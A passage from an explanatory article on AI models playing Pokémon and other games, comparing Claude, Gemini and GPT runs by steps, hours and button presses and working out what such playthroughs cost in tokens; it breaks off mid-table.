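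Another viewer replied that Opus 4.6 did see the tile. In its written reasoning, it sometimes noted that the tile looked different and considered what it might be. Often it mistook the tile for an item and ignored it, or decided it was decoration. Occasionally it guessed correctly and pushed the boulder there on purpose. It once wrote down what a switch looks like, which helped it with later puzzles until it deleted the note while cleaning up its memory.

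On this account, Claude mainly lacked a sensible way to approach the puzzle. A child looking for the place to put a boulder would first look for an unusual tile, then work out how to get the boulder there. Opus 4.6 sometimes proposed this, but then got distracted by a ladder or another detail and went back to trying random positions. It also couldn't remember what an item looks like, whereas a child who has played for 20 hours has seen many items and can tell when something isn't one.

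The reply is more convincing about Opus 4.6, because a model that describes a tile in writing must have received some information about it. But vision could still have mattered. If the tile looked only slightly unusual, Opus 4.6 could easily have dismissed it, and a sharper image could have made the right guess more obvious. Running Opus 4.6 again with the zoom tool that Hershey later added would help settle the question.

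Claude could also lose its progress in Victory Road by using Dig, a move that takes the player straight out of a cave, because leaving resets the puzzles. Earlier Claude models had tended to use Dig when they were confused, and then had to redo everything with only their notes to help them.

### Opus 4.7 finishes the game

Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. It was better than Opus 4.6 in several ways, and one of the improvements happened to remove the last obstacle. The viewer who wrote up the run did not consider the new model a clear leap over Opus 4.6.

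That improvement was in vision. Besides the boulder switches, Opus 4.7 could see the trees that Cut removes, though it didn't always recognise that it could cut them. It was also less likely to wrongly identify something as the object it was looking for. It could avoid battles with other trainers because it recognised that they start when the player walks into a trainer's line of sight. Opus 4.5 had treated those battles as random.

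Seeing the switch didn't always lead to a quick solution. In one case, Opus 4.7 had a note and a stored screenshot showing a switch to the left, but took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

Unlike earlier models, this one had stored screenshots, which gave it a record of how things looked that didn't depend on describing them well in words. According to the write-up, the screenshots helped a little but didn't determine the run's outcome.

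Opus 4.7 also gave up on failing tactics sooner. This helped within a puzzle, where it would try another approach rather than repeat the last one, but it helped less when Claude gave up on a whole dungeon. In Rock Tunnel, it ran into difficulty and left to get Flash, a move that lights up dark caves. A human player needs the light, but Claude's harness already marked the walkable squares, so the trip gained it nothing. In Silph Co., it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out where to use the Card Key. It left, did something else, and understood the door when it came back. Compared with earlier runs, it left many more dungeons partway through and finished them later, which wasted time on travel.

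Opus 4.7 was also lucky. When it received the item that teaches Dig, its team was already full and none of its Pokémon could learn the move. It later threw the item away to make room in its bag. Some viewers considered this important because Claude could no longer use Dig to leave Victory Road in a moment of confusion. Another thought Dig would have slowed the run but not ended it, because Opus 4.7 had recorded its puzzle solutions well enough to repeat them efficiently several times. The second view seems better supported, but Claude did play the hardest part of the game without the move that had most often undone its progress.

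Claude needed a couple of attempts to beat the Elite Four. After losing a close match against the Champion, it bought healing items and revives, tried again, and used a revive in the final battle.

There is no reliable count of the steps in the whole run. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives about 112,000 but cites no source. That figure may be a mix-up, because it is also the number of steps that Opus 4.5 spent in the Cinnabar mansion.

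### Fable 5 and FireRed

The following month, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and reported in one sentence and a video caption that the model had finished Pokémon FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The video is a time-lapse of the whole game, and according to its caption, Claude had only raw screenshots.

If the description is accurate, Fable 5 played without almost all of the navigation aids Hershey had built for Claude. It had no state text giving its location and no coloured squares marking where it could walk. Opus 4.7 had played with both only a month earlier, though it may not have needed them.

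But Anthropic published very little about the run. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* lists what is missing:

- the number of steps and tokens
- the cost
- the number of attempts
- the code of the harness, or a definition of "minimal"

Anthropic also didn't explain whether the game paused while Claude was thinking. Of the missing details, the number of attempts matters most for judging the model, because a model that finishes on its first try is much more reliable than one that finishes once in twenty tries, and the video would look the same in both cases. The harness must also have had some kind of memory, since a whole playthrough doesn't fit in the context window, and the design of that memory could have made a large difference.

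Planned Obsolescence puts the run at about 50 hours, again without a source, but the figure is at least plausible. Qingze Hu, the blogger who replicated the run, needed 6 hours and 45 minutes for 2,000 steps and estimated that this covered about a tenth of the main story. At that pace, the whole game would take 65 to 70 hours.

Anthropic did compare Fable 5 with the previous model, Opus 4.8, on a different game, Slay the Spire, in which the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower. Access to memory files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. This suggests that Fable 5 benefits more from its own notes. It would have needed those notes in FireRed, where it had little else to rely on.

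### Fable 5 in other hands

Hu's runs, unlike Anthropic's, come with full logs. The FireRed run used a Chinese fan translation and a harness that was probably at least as sparse as Anthropic's. By step 72, Fable 5 had its first Pokémon and had won its first battle. It delivered Professor Oak's parcel by step 278, reached Pewter City at step 1,381 and won the first badge at step 1,785. On the stream, 3.7 Sonnet took more than 5,000 steps to reach Pewter City in Pokémon Red, even with much more help. Some of the difference is because Fable 5 pressed several buttons in most steps.

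It still made mistakes that viewers of the stream would have recognized, such as retesting walls it should have remembered and taking obviously unnecessary detours. But it recovered quickly and never pursued a single wrong idea for days.

In August 2026, Fable 5 played Pokémon Sapphire (Hu, *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, 2026). It won its first badge at about step 1,110, nearly 700 steps sooner than in FireRed. When it reached the 2,000-step limit, it was standing in front of the second gym leader with a battle plan in its notes.

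Hu had changed the harness's instructions so that they no longer told Claude what to write down or advised it to press only a few buttons at a time. Claude then turned its notes into something closer to a manual, with plans for particular opponents, the positions of moves in the menu and a small map of the town. It also averaged 4.3 presses per step, up from 3.3. Hu credits these changes with most of the improvement. That may be right, but it's hard to be sure from a single run of a different game.

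Claude left one error uncorrected in its notes. It wrote at the top that it was playing Pokémon Ruby, but the game was Sapphire, the sister version. The two have different villains, and Claude wrote down both possible names but never checked the screen to see which game it was. This error did no harm, but the same habit ruined some early runs, when a wrong guess got into the notes and stayed there.

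Hu also tried two games in which Fable 5 did much worse. In Pokémon Crystal, it failed to cross Route 29, the first road in the game, in 763 steps and three attempts from the beginning. It correctly treated ledges as one-way, tested the gaps one after another and recorded which had failed, but the money for the run ran out before it found the way through.

The other was *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game from January 2026 for which Fable 5 had almost certainly never read a walkthrough. After 2,000 steps, Fable 5 was midway through the first mission, a point a human player would reach in 40 to 60 minutes. It learned a lot in that time, as Hu describes in *The Brave Wanderer*. After losing a battle against another recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won.

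Fable 5 had the most trouble finding its way around. At step 456, it stood in front of a red-roofed building that it said looked like a Pokémon Center, but walked on because it was searching for a warehouse. At step 1,570, a character gave it an errand at that Pokémon Center. Fable 5 wrote the errand down correctly but went back to its base because it didn't connect the destination with the building it had seen. At step 1,968, it was still guessing which staircase might lead to the town.

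Hu concludes that Fable 5 understands the story and keeps good notes, but has trouble turning a series of pictures into a map. Fable 5 tried to make up for this by inventing a map notation in its notes, with letters for directions and symbols for the floor pads that led from room to room, but the notation didn't include the Pokémon Center.

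## Steps, hours and button presses: how long a playthrough takes

In Hu's FireRed run, Fable 5 took 2,000 steps in six hours and 45 minutes. At the pace of GPT-5's run through Pokémon Crystal, 2,000 steps would have taken about 42 hours. How long a playthrough looks depends on the unit, and people who report these runs often don't explain which unit they are using.

### The four units

A step count is roughly the number of decisions the model made. Karten and colleagues use a slightly narrower measure, counting one action each time the agent sends button presses to the emulator, however many it sends at once. This excludes cycles in which the model only edits its notes. Other writers call much the same thing a turn or a move.

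A button press is a single input to the game, such as "up" or A. It is the closest unit to what a human player does, but few reports of these runs use it. It also has to be defined, because a harness can count holding "up" for ten squares as one press or ten.

*SpeedrunBench* measures time inside the game in frames. A frame is one picture drawn by the console, and the Game Boy draws about 60 a second. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames to earn the first badge in Pokémon Blue, which is about 45 minutes at normal speed.

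Wall-clock time is real elapsed time, including the time the model spends thinking and, usually, any time the provider's servers are down. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model, gives hours rather than actions because some models take much longer over each action than others. Counting steps favors a model that thinks for two minutes before every move over one that makes several quick guesses in the same time.

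Journalists have mixed these units up. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 needed 6,470 steps and o3 needed 18,184, and describes this as almost a third of the time. TweakTown similarly calls GPT-5 three times as quick. GPT-5 may well have been much faster in hours too, but step counts don't measure time. TechRadar also treats the steps as the hero's footsteps, when they are the model's decisions. Human players press buttons more than 6,470 times just to reach the second gym, so that many footsteps wouldn't get anyone near the end.

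### How each figure can fall without better play

The step count is the easiest measure to change. If a conversation in the game takes ten presses of A, a model that can send only one press per step needs ten steps, while a model that can send five needs two, though the conversation takes about as long on screen. Opus 4.7 could queue more presses per step than earlier Claude models, so part of any drop in its step count comes from that change rather than from better decisions.

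Hu's runs suggest how large this effect can be. Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 steps in FireRed and about 1,110 in Sapphire, a drop of 38%. But it averaged 3.3 presses per step in FireRed and 4.3 in Sapphire. If those averages also held before the first badge, it made about 5,900 presses in FireRed and 4,800 in Sapphire, a drop of only 19%. About half of the apparent improvement therefore came from making more presses per step.

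A pathfinding tool has an even larger effect. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Gemini's pathfinder could find routes up to 50 moves long, and in extreme cases 150, but it often had to reason over more than 100,000 tokens to do so. If the developer counts only the main agent's actions, this reasoning takes time but doesn't add to the action count. The same is true of the critic, which reviewed the play every 25 turns, according to Google's description of the harness, reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026).

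Pathfinding also reduces button presses, because the program computes the shortest route. The number of frames depends on whether the game pauses while the model thinks. If it does, a model can think for an hour without adding a frame. Speeding up the text and turning off battle animations in the game's options also reduces the number of frames. In the benchmark by Karten and colleagues, the game runs at a fixed frame rate and doesn't wait for the model, so frames and hours measure the same thing.

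A playthrough takes fewer hours when the provider's servers get faster or have fewer outages, when the developer runs the emulator above normal speed, or when several agents share the work. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports a run that would amount to 108 hours of agent time if all four worked throughout. Those agents also wrote 2,783 programs. Since one program can carry out a long series of actions, a count of the models' decisions would be a poor measure of how much happened in the game.

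### The Gemini and GPT playthroughs

The table lists the completed Pokémon games reported for Gemini and GPT models. The last column is the hours divided by the steps. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Model and game | Harness | Steps | Hours | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first run | Gemini stream, changed during the run | About 106,500 | 813 | 27 |
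| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second run | Gemini stream, fixed | 36,801 | 406.5 | 40 |
| o3, Red | GPT stream | 18,184 | – | – |
| GPT-5, Red | GPT stream | 6,470 | About 168 (a week) | About 93 |
| GPT-5, Crystal | GPT stream | 9,517 | 202 | 76 |
| GPT-5.1, Crystal | GPT stream | 9,454 | 108 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Crystal | Gemini stream, same as for 2.5 Pro in the race | 24,178 | About 424 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, game not named | – | – | 173 | – |
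| Gemini, Blue, around March 2026 | Gemini stream, without minimap or ready-made helpers | – | – | – |

Karten and colleagues mention the 173-hour run as an example of a result that nobody can properly compare with the others. They ask whether it was better than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road, but don't name the game. GPT-5's time on Crystal comes from a Steemit blog post, *GPT-5 Conquers Pokémon Crystal & Google Translate Gets Gemini-Powered Upgrade*. This is a weak source, though the time is plausible for that number of steps.

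The reported length of a playthrough also depends on when the clock starts and stops. Gemini's first run lasted from March 28 to May 2, 2025, and its 813 hours cover almost every hour in between. The second run's 406.5 hours count only from a reset on May 22. According to *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, the project's developer, Joel Zhang, launched that run on May 17 and reset it so that it would begin together with a new Claude run.

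Crystal can be considered finished at two different points. The first is when the player has won eight badges and beaten the Elite Four and the Champion, as in Pokémon Red. A second region then opens with eight more badges, followed by a hidden final opponent called Red, the hero of the earlier game. Gemini 3 Pro's figures cover the game up to the fight with Red. It isn't clear that the GPT figures do, so the difference between 424 hours and 108 may partly reflect how much of the game the models played.

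### Where the time goes

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 40 seconds per action in its second run and spent very little of that moving the character. Walking one square takes about a quarter of a second, so walking 20 squares takes five seconds. If the average action took five seconds on screen, gameplay would account for about 51 hours of the run, roughly twice what a human needs for the main story. The other 355 hours, or 87%, would be thinking by Gemini and its helpers, plus network and harness delays. The five-second average is a guess, but at ten seconds, thinking and delays would still take up three quarters of the run.

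In Jev's run, by contrast, the model's answers took up at most about 6% of the average 8.4 seconds per decision. The "under a week" that Downing reports presumably also includes building the program around Jev.

The speed-ups in the table differ in how much the number of steps and the time per step changed. Between Gemini's two runs of Pokémon Blue, the number of actions fell by 65%, but the hours fell only by half because each action took longer. A likely reason is that Gemini had its pathfinder from the start of the second run. A call to the pathfinder is slow, but it can replace dozens of short moves.

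Most of that improvement reflects differences in how the runs were set up. Zhang was still building the harness during the first run, so the 813 hours include the time Gemini spent stuck before he added the tools it needed. The second run used a slightly newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have helped. Zhang had also added an instruction to act as a player completely new to the game, which Google thinks plausibly reduced hallucinations.

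The second run could have been much shorter. Gemini went through the Seafoam Islands, a difficult but optional dungeon, and needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion. After some of its defeats, it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown back to the Elite Four. It also tried to restore hit points with Full Heal, which despite its name only cures conditions such as poison. When asked directly what the item does, Gemini answered correctly.

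GPT-5 made 64% fewer decisions, or steps, than o3 on Pokémon Red. TweakTown attributes this to fewer hallucinations and better navigation and planning. Better play is probably the main reason, since a model that misreads the map less often has fewer moves to undo. But GPT-5 could also have sent more button presses per step than o3, and the step counts alone aren't enough to tell.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 took almost the same number of steps to finish Crystal, 9,517 and 9,454, but GPT-5.1 finished in a little over half the time. If the two runs ended at the same point in the game and used a similar number of button presses per step, the gameplay must have taken about as long in both, and almost all of the 94 hours saved would be time spent thinking and waiting. GPT-5.1 may have reasoned more briefly, which would be an improvement if its decisions were just as good, or OpenAI's servers may have been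 faster. Either way, it would be misleading to present the shorter time as evidence that GPT-5.1 found a much better way through the game.

### The Crystal race

The best controlled comparison is a race that Zhang streamed in late 2025, in which Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Crystal in the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro won easily, but accounts disagree about how far Gemini 2.5 Pro got.

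Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat Red without losing a battle, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had only four badges. 80aj's *AI Agent Showdown* (2025) adds that the newer model needed half as many turns and 60% fewer tokens. Diakov, on the site AIgazine, gives 24,178 turns for Gemini 3 Pro and 42,108 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and says both models finished the game.

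The four-badge account is much more likely to be right. 80aj describes Gemini 2.5 Pro going in circles in the Olivine Lighthouse, which players usually reach soon after the fourth badge. Quantum Zeitgeist also gives a projected finishing time of 69 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the run was still unfinished.

The 42,108 figure is probably the number of turns Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken when Gemini 3 Pro finished, and Diakov seems to have mistaken it for the number needed to finish the game. Gemini 3 Pro finished after about 424 hours. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took 42,108 turns in that time, it averaged 36 seconds per turn, close to the 40 seconds it had averaged in its second run of Pokémon Blue.

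So "half the turns" can't refer to the whole game. It most likely refers to the part up to the fourth badge, the last milestone that both models reached. The 60% saving in tokens also suggests this, because over the whole game Gemini 3 Pro's total would be about 87% below the projection for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 3 Pro was about two, four or eight times as efficient as Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on whether efficiency is measured in turns, days or tokens. The figure for turns compares how many each model took to reach the same badge. The figures for days and tokens cover the full game, so they rely on a guess about how long Gemini 2.5 Pro would have taken to earn the remaining 12 badges. That is hard to predict, because an agent lost in a lighthouse might get out the next day or not for weeks.

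The hour count also makes Gemini 3 Pro look slower than it is. In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Zhang writes that it was often overloaded, with "long spans of downtime" that affected the older model much less. Gemini 3 Pro's average of 63 seconds per turn includes those waits, so the same decisions would have taken fewer hours on a less busy server.

Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer turns than Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because it played better. In the puzzle at the eighth gym, the data from the game's memory didn't show which boulders had already fallen, and Gemini 3 Pro got out of a loop by looking at the screenshot instead. It also estimated an opponent's remaining health from the screenshot, since the harness didn't supply that number, and worked out how much damage its attacks would do. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned its battles poorly and spent too much time training its team.

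Gemini 3 Pro also increased how much it could do in one turn. The harness didn't allow the complicated series of button presses needed to rename a Pokémon, but it did let the model define its own tools. Gemini 3 Pro wrote one called "press_sequence", which sent a whole series at once. Models using the same harness can therefore make different numbers of presses per turn. It seems fair to credit Gemini 3 Pro for this saving because it found the shortcut itself, whereas Hershey relaxed the limits for Opus 4.7.

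It still wasted a lot of time. It spent hours in a loop because it assumed, without checking, that left and right controlled the in-game radio, which actually used up and down. It also often made errors in its tool calls, which used up turns without doing anything in the game. The last battle, against Red, took seven hours, or about 400 turns at the run's average pace.

Readers of Zhang's post pointed out that he ran each model only once. This is a serious problem for the twofold figure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own two runs to the third badge differed by nearly a factor of two. It matters less for the overall result, because Gemini 3 Pro went on to win 12 more badges and never lost a battle, and luck is unlikely to explain most of that. Since both models played the same game with the same harness, this result reflects a difference between models more clearly than any other in the table.

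### Compared with human players

People take about 26 hours to finish the main story of Red or Blue. Gemini's two runs took about 31 and 16 times as long, and GPT-5's run of Red took between six and seven times as long. GPT-5.1 took about three times as long as a human on Crystal. If the unsourced figure of 50 hours for Fable 5's FireRed run is right, that run took less than twice the human time of 30 hours.

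The human figures are averages. The fastest speedrunner that Karten and colleagues timed finished the opening of Pokémon Emerald in 18 minutes, less than a quarter of the average player's time. People also don't play around the clock. A child who plays for an hour a day needs almost four weeks to finish Red, while an agent that runs continuously can take 168 hours and finish in a week.

Gemini's second run took slightly longer than Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which a crowd of viewers finished Red in 392 hours (16 days and 8 hours). Unlike the crowd, Gemini had a pathfinder, but it also needed 40 seconds for each decision.

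The ratio of agent time to human time has fallen quickly, but it depends on both how well the agent plays and how fast it responds. If thinking and waiting took up 87% of Gemini's second run, a server ten times as fast would have cut it from 406.5 hours to under 90, even with the same seven attempts at the Elite Four and unnecessary trips through Victory Road. But in games that don't wait for the player, a slow response can itself be a bad move. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports a run of a three-dimensional puzzle game that people usually finish in about three hours. Some of Portal's puzzles depend on timing, so it matters whether the game paused while the model was thinking.

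## What a playthrough costs and how the bill has changed

Providers bill for every token a model reads or writes, so the cost of a playthrough depends on the number of steps and the number of tokens in each one. Some tokens cost far more than others. New input, such as the latest screenshot, is the part of a request that the model hasn't processed before. Cached input is earlier history that the provider has kept from a previous step. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning. With average token counts per step, the bill comes to:

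*cost = steps × (new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price)*

The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come mostly from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Anthropic charges extra for new input that it saves for reuse, so the table lists that price in a separate column.

| Model | New input | New input, saved for reuse | Cached input | Output |
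|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | 5.00 | 6.25 | 0.50 | 25.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 12.50 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 12.50 | 0.25 | 50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.00 | – | 0.20 | 12.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, until November 30, 2026 | 2.00 | – | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from December 1, 2026 | 4.00 | – | 0.20 | 20.00 |

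The prices for Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, except the $10 price for saved input, which assumes Anthropic's usual 25% markup.

An output token costs five or six times as much as a new input token, and 50 to 200 times as much as a cached one. Two runs that use the same number of tokens can therefore cost very different amounts.

### Paying to re-read the history

The harness re-sends the history at every step, so the bill grows with the square of the session's length, as the software engineer Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*.

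In Hu's FireRed run with Fable 5, a typical step added 1,071 tokens to the history. If the harness had kept everything, the first step would have sent 1,071 tokens, the second 2,142, and the two-thousandth more than two million. The total would have been:

1,071 × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 2,000) = 1,071 × 2,000 × 2,001 ÷ 2 ≈ 2.14 billion tokens

At Fable 5's price of $10 per million tokens, that comes to about $21,400 for a run that got one badge. Doubling the number of steps would quadruple the cost. But the one-badge run couldn't have finished this way, because the history would have filled Fable 5's one-million-token context window after about 930 steps.

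Compaction stops this growth, so doubling the number of steps only doubles the total number of tokens. Hu's harness compacted every 20 steps, so each group of 20 used only 1,071 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or about 225,000 tokens. Over 2,000 steps, that adds up to 22.5 million tokens, about 1/95 of the total without compaction.

Prompt caching makes the remaining repeats cheaper. When a request begins with the same tokens as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier work on them and, for Fable 5, charges a tenth of the normal price. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to save tokens for five minutes and twice the input price to save them for an hour. Five minutes is enough for this game, since Hu's steps took 12 seconds on average, and the savings exceed the five-minute surcharge the first time the model reads the tokens again. Caching alone wouldn't stop the growth, though. Even at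 the cached price, re-reading 2.14 billion tokens would cost over $2,100.

The cache works only up to the first difference between two requests. Each request to Claude starts with the list of tools, but Hu once left that list out of the requests for summaries because the model didn't need tools to write them. The provider then had to process the whole history again as new input. Hu estimates that this one-line mistake accounted for 24% of the cost of a run.

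A developer can also choose how often the agent compacts its history. With a summary every 20 steps, the average step re-reads about 10,700 tokens of history, which costs 1.1 cents with Fable 5. With a summary every 100 steps, about the interval on the Gemini stream, the average step re-reads about 53,500 tokens, which costs 5.4 cents. Fable 5.2 has a lower price for cached input, so the longer history costs only 1.1 cents. Developers may therefore use the lower price to keep more history, in which case the bill won't fall much.

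### What Hu paid for one badge

*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* is the most detailed public account of what a Pokémon run costs. Hu's harness has about 800 lines of code. Where Anthropic's description of its own run left out a detail, Hu tried to choose the harder option. Fable 5 got one attempt and couldn't reload a saved game. The code stopped the run if the message for any step contained more than a screenshot, the model's notes and the fixed question.

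| Milestone | Step | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| First battle won | 72 | $1.58 |
| Professor Oak's parcel delivered | 278 | $7.24 |
| Trainers in Viridian Forest beaten | 679 | $21.85 |
| Arrival in Pewter City | 1,381 | $50.14 |
| First badge | 1,785 | $65.40 |
| Step limit | 2,000 | $73.50 |

More than half the money went on the stretch between delivering the parcel and reaching Pewter City, most of it in and around Viridian Forest. The cost per step also rose, from 2.2 cents at the start to about 4 cents in the forest. A likely reason is the growing length of the model's notes, which the harness resent at every step.

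Hu gives the input tokens for one typical step in the middle of the run. The output figure below is the average for the whole run and comes from Hu's later article on *Team Rocket Edition*.

| Part of the step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, not saved | 2 | $10.00 | Almost nothing |
| New input, saved to the cache | 1,071 | $12.50 | 1.3 cents |
| Cached input | 18,683 | $1.00 | 1.9 cents |
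| Output | 257 | $50.00 | 1.3 cents |
| Total | 20,013 | | 4.5 cents |

Without caching, the same step would cost 21 cents.

The average step in the run cost only 3.7 cents. The example may have cost more because it came late in a 20-step cycle, when the history was nearly at its longest. The run's total cost is consistent with this explanation. The 513,000 output tokens cost $25.65. If every step saved 1,071 tokens to the cache, that cost another $26.80. This leaves about $21 for cached input, enough for 21 million tokens, or 10,500 per step, which is close to the 10,700 expected if the history starts over every 20 steps.

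The three parts of the bill were similar in size, even though cached input made up about 89% of the tokens. Without caching, the run would have cost about $258.

Hu also cut some smaller expenses. An early run limited replies to 1,024 tokens, and 32 of them broke off while the model was still reasoning. These replies ended without a command to the game, so Hu paid for steps in which nothing happened. Hu raised the limit to 8,192 tokens. Enlarging the screenshots to twice their original size instead of three times halved the cost of processing them, and Fable 5 could still read the Chinese text.

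### From one badge to the whole game

Hu estimated that finishing FireRed at this pace would take tens of thousands of steps and cost "low four figures in dollars". The estimate assumes that a person needs about 25 hours to finish the game and that the 2,000 steps moved the in-game clock forward by about 19 minutes. But 25 hours is about 79 times 19 minutes, so by those figures the whole game would take about 158,000 steps, more than Hu estimated. At 3.7 cents per step, it would cost about $5,800, and it would take about 22 days.

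The 19 minutes conflict with Hu's statement that the game ran in real time and never paused while Fable 5 was thinking. FireRed's clock counts whenever the game is running, so after six hours and 45 minutes it should have advanced by about that much. Hu also told the model in its instructions that the game "only advances when you act". The clock and the instructions both suggest that the game stopped between steps.

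Yet 19 minutes seems too short even if the game paused. Fable 5 made about 6,700 button presses, which leaves an average of 0.17 seconds for each. Walking one square takes longer than that, and the run also included many battles with animations. The clock reading may be wrong, perhaps because it came from a save made partway through. Hu has published the harness, so reading the code should settle whether the game paused.

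Whether the game pauses between steps matters mainly for the cost estimate. A person's 25 hours include time spent reading and deciding, but a clock that stops between steps leaves out all of the model's thinking time. Nineteen minutes on that clock could therefore cover much more of the story than 19 minutes of a person's play.

The share of the story Fable 5 covered is therefore a better basis for the estimate. If it covered about a tenth, as Hu estimates, the whole game would take about 20,000 steps and cost about $735, an eighth of the other estimate.

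Even so, $735 is probably too low for a typical attempt, because it assumes that Fable 5 would never get badly stuck. One dungeon can cost more than everything before it. Opus 4.5 spent 50,000 steps in the Silph Co. tower, which would cost over $1,800 at Hu's cost per step. So "low four figures" may be about right, although Hu's calculation doesn't support it.

### Two complete games in autumn 2026

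Two other games now have reported costs for a complete playthrough.

In Portal, the player gets through a series of rooms using a device that opens linked holes in the walls. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play it from start to finish in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, this took 3,336 tool calls and about 24 hours, and the tokens would have cost $571.18 at list prices.

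The game paused while Astra was thinking. During each pause, Astra received screenshots and the character's position, then sent a series of inputs, which the software carried out with the game running. Without the pauses, the video lasts about two hours, so Astra spent about 22 of the 24 hours thinking. The pauses made the timed puzzles much easier because Astra could plan each move for as long as it liked. CozyBlaze says the run shouldn't count as a benchmark.

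Each tool call cost 17 cents on average, more than four times as much as one of Hu's steps. A Portal room is three-dimensional and one call can contain a long plan, so each call may have required more reasoning.

Minecraft is a much longer game set in a world made of blocks. To finish it, the player gathers materials, makes tools, collects rare items in an underworld called the Nether, and uses them to find and open a portal to the End, where a dragon lives. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents did this in 27 hours and 14 minutes.

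These agents played by writing short programs, such as one to walk to a certain place and mine all the iron nearby. They received the results as text and neither saw the screen nor pressed buttons. The programs used Mineflayer, a library of commands for controlling a Minecraft character, which also reports exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, even blocks behind solid rock, and includes a pathfinder. The game was set to Easy. The researchers gave the agents only a paragraph stating the goal, with no strategy or roles, and the agents divided up the work in the game's chat.

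The agents wrote 2,783 programs before the dragon died, and 22% of the programs ended in an error. Unlike Portal, this game kept running while the agents were thinking. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time, and the four characters died 605 times in total, mostly to monsters.

Some of their work was very good. To find the portal, one agent threw two magic items that fly towards it, recorded both directions, and calculated where the lines crossed. The result was only 43 metres off, at a distance of 1.3 kilometres. But the dragon took nearly 14 hours, more than half the run. Crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing it, and no agent pointed this out and found a way to reach them until about 21 hours into the run. If the team spent money at a steady rate, it spent about $150 in the End before it started on the crystals.

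The researchers report about 1.35 billion input tokens, 91% of them cached, and 16 million output tokens, over roughly 24,000 calls to the model. With Gemini 4 Argon's introductory prices, the formula gives:

- $243 for 121.5 million new input tokens
- $123 for about 1.23 billion cached input tokens
- $160 for 16 million output tokens

That makes $526, which matches the researchers' figure of about $520. This total covers only the four players up to the win. Including a fifth agent that watched and reported on the run, and another day of activity after the win, the whole session cost about $810.

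The introductory price ended on November 30, 2026, so the same run would now cost about $1,040.

### Why a token total isn't a bill

Gemini 3 Pro used 1.88 billion tokens in its run through Pokémon Crystal, according to Quantum Zeitgeist. A reader discussing *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* multiplied that total by the output price of $12 per million tokens and got $22,560. Another reader replied that the price would have to fall by a factor of a thousand before people could try it on their own games.

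But the run would have cost $3,760 if all the tokens had been new input at $2 per million, and $376 if they had all been cached input at $0.20 per million. We can't tell from the token total alone which of these figures is closest to the actual cost.

The highest figure is impossible in practice because Gemini 3 Pro would have had to average more than 1,200 tokens per second for about 424 hours, including the long periods when Google's servers were overloaded. It would also have had to write about 78,000 tokens per turn, based on Diakov's turn count. Willison (2025), in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription*, puts the limit for a single reply at 64,000. That limit alone doesn't rule out the figure, because Gemini could call helper agents within a turn.

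Nearly all the tokens must have been input, as in the Minecraft run, where output was 1.2% of the total. If the Crystal run had the same mix of output, new input and cached input, it would have cost about $940. This is a rough guess, because Zhang's harness may have used the cache less well, and Google charges more when a single request exceeds 200,000 tokens. Still, the cost was probably much closer to $1,000 than to $22,560.

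The same mistake would turn the Minecraft run's $520 into more than $13,600.

### Why costs change

A playthrough can get cheaper because the model takes fewer steps, uses fewer tokens per step, or costs less per token. A better harness can reduce both the number of steps and the tokens per step. Often, a change that lowers one of these three raises another.

Taking fewer steps has probably saved Claude the most money. Opus 4.5 had taken about 230,000 steps when it got stuck in Victory Road, while Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000. Both models have the same list prices, so if they used about as many tokens per step, the later model got there for 87% less. Opus tokens cost half as much as Fable 5's. At half the average cost of Hu's steps, the two runs would cost about $4,200 and $550, but the real figures could be quite different because the stream's harness sends different information.

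**Tokens per turn.** In the early part of the Crystal race, Gemini 3 Pro used 60% fewer tokens than Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly because it took half as many turns. It used only about 20% fewer tokens per turn.

Using more tokens per step can also save money. Hu's runs all had a limit of 2,000 steps, and the Sapphire figures come from Hu's article on that game.

| Model and game | Total cost | Cents per step | Output tokens per step | Furthest point |
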